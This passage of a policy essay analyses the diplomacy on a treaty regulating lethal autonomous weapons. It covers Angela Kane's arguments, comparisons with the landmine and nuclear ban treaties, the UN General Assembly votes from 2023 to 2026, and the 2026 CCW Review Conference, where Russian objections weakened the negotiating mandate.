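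The objection applies more broadly than Kane stated. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came out of the General Assembly, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In 2020 Kane nevertheless considered that treaty a success because it strengthened a norm. Two years later she seemed to want a treaty to change the behavior of the states that have the weapons. She may have meant that a norm eventually does this, but she did not explain how.

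Kane took some hope from the history of landmines. She had been responsible for mine clearance in UN peacekeeping operations, and she remembered the United States defending mines as cheap and effective. Within perhaps 15 to 18 years, she said, people had come to see them as reprehensible. States had been discussing autonomous weapons for only nine or ten years. She did not say when she started counting, so the comparison is loose. By 2022 the mine ban treaty had 164 parties, against 126 for the CCW, and had led to the destruction of more than 55 million mines. China, Russia and the United States were among the 33 states that had not joined.

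Autonomous weapons seem less likely to follow the same path. Many of the governments that joined the Mine Ban Treaty had mines to destroy, so the treaty achieved a great deal even without the largest powers. If, as Kane said in 2020, most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons do not have them, they would have little to give up, and the treaty's effect would depend almost entirely on changing the behaviour of states outside it.

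A treaty can influence states outside it. Human Rights Watch reports that many of the 47 countries that hold cluster munitions but have not joined the treaty banning them are phasing them out. It also points out that more than half of the world's stockpilers took part in negotiating that treaty, so states that hold a weapon do not always stay away from talks to ban it. Its evidence on nuclear weapons is thinner. It treats the nuclear powers' absence from the TPNW negotiations as an advantage, because they were not there to weaken the text. It also credits the TPNW with stronger norms and new standards for helping victims, though neither has led to the removal of any warheads.

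The landmine campaign also had survivors, who lobbied delegates inside and outside the conference hall, and years of evidence from Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia. The kind of public pressure Kane hoped for would be easier to build after autonomous weapons had killed many civilians, but a treaty would then come too late to prevent those deaths.

Landmines have since become a less encouraging example. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which borders all five and never joined the treaty. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that states accepting a ban on autonomous weapons would deprive themselves of a technology that might prove decisive, while the states investing most in it would probably stay out. Wendell Wallach, who hosted the podcast, suggested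 to Kane that even states that had joined a treaty might not keep to it in wartime, and she agreed.

Five departures from a treaty with more than 160 members are not a collapse. At the treaty's 2025 meeting, 18 states reaffirmed their "unwavering commitment" in *Championing Humanitarian Disarmament and Mine Action*, a joint statement delivered by Mexico. One of them was Norway, which also borders Russia. Still, the states that left were those with the most reason to fear an enemy outside the treaty, which is the situation Kane's objection describes. Governments would probably feel this pressure more strongly over autonomous weapons if those proved more important in battle than mines.

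### The case for staying in Geneva

Supporters of the CCW argue that it is the only forum where all the main military powers take part. In an essay written after the General Assembly had begun to vote on the subject, four SIPRI researchers warned that an agreement without those powers would have limited effect. They added that the CCW is one of the few places where major powers still discuss arms control. Parallel talks could duplicate work or produce incompatible rules, and states might bring the same geopolitical disputes to the new forum. Some governments also thought it fair to let the GGE finish its mandate first.

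Some states that wanted a treaty told Human Rights Watch privately that taking the talks outside the CCW might look like bad faith, especially after delegations had put forward three new proposals in March 2022. A group led by the United States had proposed principles and best practices, the United Kingdom had suggested a manual on existing law, and others wanted a protocol with prohibitions and regulations. Human Rights Watch replied that a new process would be open to every state and need not stop work in the CCW. It considered the first two proposals too weak and the protocol unrealistic under the consensus rule.

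The powers' presence in Geneva is useful only if they will agree to something there. In 2021 the United States was promoting a code of conduct, and Russia would accept at most a manual or a compendium of existing law. The realistic choice was therefore between a voluntary document these states might sign and a binding treaty they would not. Both do poorly on Kane's test of effectiveness. A manual could bring some military practice into line, but it would leave each government free to decide how much human control to keep. The SIPRI researchers have a stronger point about the value of contact between rivals, but states can keep that contact while they negotiate elsewhere.

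Kane's standard requires a rule that the major powers would accept because it suits them. Russell had tried to find one in 2015, when he told diplomats in Geneva that small autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction and threaten strong states too. His model was biological weapons, which President Nixon renounced in 1969 after concluding that they would reduce American security.

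A political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose letter Issues printed alongside Kane's, drew a different lesson from that case. In his view, the major powers gave up biological weapons because their nuclear weapons served the same purpose. He saw no likely substitute for autonomous weapons, so he expected no major power to give them up. He proposed first trying to stop advanced versions from spreading, then building norms about their use. That would still require much from the major powers, including security guarantees for countries that forgo these weapons.

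Russell also described a compromise that a small group of advocates and opponents had discussed in Boston in 2019. States would ban only autonomous weapons below a certain size and explosive payload, much as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. This would rule out swarms of small drones that hunt people, while the major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing but far from ideal, because states would be conceding that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit. In her letter, Kane recommends his essay as "mandatory reading" but does not mention the compromise, which addresses the problem she said she could not solve.

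## The General Assembly resolutions and the 2026 Review Conference

Kane seems to have said nothing in public about autonomous weapons since September 2022, so this section covers events that bear on her earlier claims, not her views of those events. She was due to give an online talk on 29 September 2026, but Young Professionals in Foreign Policy's *The UN and the Nuclear Threat* (2026) lists its subjects as nuclear disarmament and her UN career.

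### Four votes in New York

Kane predicted in 2018 that opponents of a treaty would resist moving the subject to the General Assembly, where they have no veto. Supporters took it there anyway, and in December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons (78/241) by 152 votes to 4, asking Secretary-General António Guterres for a report. In December 2024 it voted by 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York (79/62). These took place in May 2025 and were open to states outside the CCW.

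Stop Killer Robots (2025) told that meeting that more than 120 states had publicly backed a new treaty. Human Rights Watch had counted just over 70 in 2022, the year Kane said a treaty was further away than in 2013. A treaty came a good deal closer after she spoke, measured by the number of governments in favour.

The First Committee voted 156 to 5 in favour of the third resolution in November 2025. The United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, voted against it, as did Russia, which had also opposed the first two. The resolution sent the matter back to Geneva, where the CCW's members were to finish drafting the elements of an instrument.

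Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for another resolution on 29 October 2026. This was presumably also a committee vote, since the full Assembly usually votes on the First Committee's texts in December. Committee and plenary totals are not strictly comparable, but support has clearly been large in all four years.

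None of the resolutions opened negotiations, and the veto cannot explain that. In 2016 the proposal for a conference on nuclear weapons got 123 votes in the First Committee, and the full Assembly then convened the conference with only 113. The resolutions on autonomous weapons got more votes than that, probably because their sponsors asked for less. A government could vote for a report or a round of consultations without accepting a treaty, as the United States did twice. If the sponsors had proposed a negotiating conference, they would have lost some of this support, though perhaps not their majority.

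They also had reasons to wait. The GGE's mandate ran until 2026, so sending the matter back to the CCW in 2025 let the group finish its work. It also kept the main military powers involved and postponed the argument about where to negotiate until the Review Conference.

Kane's prediction was right about Russia but fits the American votes less well, because the United States accepted a discussion in the Assembly for two years before it turned against the resolutions. The Assembly is a way around the veto, as Kane said, but only if the majority is willing to use it for a negotiation.

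### Vienna and the voluntary route

Austria hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024. It resembled the conferences that led up to the nuclear weapons ban, so it could have been a first step on either of the two routes Kane described in 2022. But the last of those conferences produced a pledge for states to sign, while the Vienna meeting ended with a chair's summary and no date for negotiations.

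Other governments preferred voluntary commitments. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which other states could endorse. Summits on military AI in the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain also produced non-binding texts. At the Spanish summit, in February 2026, only about a third of the governments present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

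Kane objects that a treaty without the main military powers would be ineffective. A voluntary text is attractive because those powers might accept it, but two of them would not sign the one in Spain.

### The rolling text

In Geneva, the GGE had been working since November 2023 under a new mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The mandate left the nature of the instrument open, so states could draft its contents without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

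Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the talks for all three years. He worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024, revisions during the March 2025 session, and another full version in May. He revised the first part, on what counts as an autonomous weapon, on two successive days in September 2025, and the next day he circulated further thoughts on the weapons' "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets.

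In 2018 Kane had complained of a chair who summarised and listed questions. In den Bosch, by contrast, gave delegations a text to debate, and it attracted a broad coalition. By late 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, 42 states were ready to negotiate on that basis. The United Nations (2025) published a joint working paper with 44 backers for the CCW's annual meeting that November. They included Austria, Brazil and Mexico, which had long wanted a treaty, but also France and Germany, which had called a ban premature in 2017, and Switzerland, which had not supported a binding instrument in 2021.

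The annual meeting itself lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate, set the dates for 2026 and adopted their report.

In March 2026, Robert in den Bosch said that progress was urgent because states had only until September to agree on the non-binding text, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. In August, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated their joint 2023 appeal for new rules and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously.

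The GGE adopted its final report by consensus in early September. An AFP story, published by Geo News as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, because nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. In a United Nations transcript, the chair of a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference also praised the group for reaching consensus on the elements of an instrument. But Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the two countries had heavily weakened the report. Lex International, which publishes Løvold's newsletter, campaigns for binding rules, so the newsletter is not a neutral source.

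Ten years earlier, Kane had written that states had not even identified the elements of a definition. They had now agreed on a definition, at least for the purposes of a report. Gill, the GGE's first chair, had argued that states needed a shared diagnosis before they could discuss remedies. By September 2026 they had something like a shared diagnosis, but they disagreed about a treaty as much as before. That makes it harder to believe that a lack of understanding had held up the talks.

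### The proposals for a treaty

In 2023 Guterres set 2026 as the target for a treaty. The Associated Press story published by KSL as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* describes the target in one place as a binding deal by the end of the year and in another as the start of negotiations. By the autumn of 2026, only the start of negotiations was still possible.

In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating for 25 days in 2027 and producing a draft protocol that year. On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee of the Review Conference, proposed a draft mandate under which states would negotiate for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, and complete a draft protocol by the end of that period. He and the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, then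 consulted the missions in Geneva privately.

Schialer's draft was the negotiating mandate that Kane had called "very unlikely" in 2018. It would have been a large change for the CCW. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is about right for rules on the weapons themselves, though it leaves out the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which deals mainly with clearing up after a conflict.

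### A week without an agenda

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the adoption of its agenda at the first session (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The dispute was about whether observers, above all the European Union, could speak. Observer organisations had long been allowed to do so, but diplomats had told Løvold that they expected Russia to object (*Russian bid to sideline the EU*, 2026).

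Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that many delegations increasingly see the EU as "disruptive" and hypocritical, because it speaks out strongly about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza. That may explain why Russia's objection found some sympathy, but not why Russia raised it at this conference. Russia had already held up the GGE's agenda in March 2022 on different grounds.

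Rauf said that states never formally adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure, and that they met informally all week. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters only that Russia's objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Either way, the week helps test one explanation Kane gave in 2022, that the trouble began when the GGE was created. She remembered the earlier informal meetings as more constructive. The Review Conference was not a GGE, and much or all of it was informal. States could talk freely, but they still needed consensus to decide anything.

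In a video message, Guterres urged the delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Most of them agreed, and by the middle of the week Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in support (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Farge puts the number at around 100. A clear majority also backed the proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

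The CCW has 128 parties, so a two-thirds majority is 86. If all 98 supporters were parties, they would have had enough votes under the rules that governed the negotiations on landmines and nuclear weapons.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold followed the draft mandate through the last two days:

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | negotiate | a legally binding protocol |
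| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | negotiate, by consensus | an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | elaborate, by consensus | an instrument |

On Thursday all the main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. Delegates had also added a sentence limiting the new text mostly to clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules developed only "where necessary". Nobody seemed to know what Friday's "framework protocol" meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached.

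Overnight the treaty's supporters gave up one point after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. They first accepted an instrument, probably a protocol, with both binding and non-binding provisions, and then dropped the reference to a protocol. By two in the morning the text no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used in his message. Both were removed, and the conference ended between four and five.

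Kane had complained in 2022 that one state could hold up a report over a single word. This was almost a literal example.

Delegates told each other that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This was a rumor, and it could have been a bargaining tactic. If it was true, no argument from other delegations that night could have changed the result. Better-trained diplomats and more scientists in the room, two of the remedies Kane proposed in 2018, would not have helped either.

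It is harder to say how much the United States contributed. It opposed binding rules, as did Israel, and Løvold blames it and Russia equally for weakening the text earlier in the week. But the specific objections he reports from the last night came from Russia. Farge also attributes the weakening of the outcome to Russia, and Rauf says Russia insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States may have been content to let Russia do the blocking. These accounts don't show whether the United States would have blocked a stronger mandate alone.

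### What the new mandate allows

States now have a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but it does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding. Even if they finish a text, they will need another consensus decision to adopt it as a protocol, so Russia and the United States can still block it at that point.

Campaigners described this as a failure, and it was one compared with Schialer's draft, but it looks a little better than earlier mandates. In 2021 the GGE was to elaborate "possible measures", and the United States objected that "instrument" sounded like a treaty. In 2023 the group was to formulate "elements of an instrument", and its task is now the instrument itself.

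Losing the word "negotiate" may also matter less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, so the loss of the word "protocol" in Geneva was more serious.

Participants' judgements of the result varied with their expectations. Thöni called it a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. So did Izumi Nakamitsu, who now holds Kane's old post at the UN, although she conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Farge that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that states were putting off the problem for two more years.

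Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven countries behind the faster timetable, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Kane had made the same point in 2013 with her comparison to the tortoise and the hare. It is less certain how far ahead the technology is. Deen counts the drones now used in Ukraine and Sudan as autonomous weapons, but people still steer many drones by remote control. The Associated Press reported a narrower claim by activists, that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet in wide use. If the activists are right, states still have some time to act before the weapons become common, but it is too late to ban them before their first use.

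Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. Rauf, more cautiously, said that the most committed states were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW, but that a separate process, like the one Norway led on cluster munitions, would depend on what the next two years produce and on whether the majority is willing to act.

The vague mandate could make that decision harder. If the GGE had been told to write a protocol by 2028 and had not done so, its failure would have been clear. A manual of good practice would also count as an instrument, and some governments might accept one as a reason to stay.
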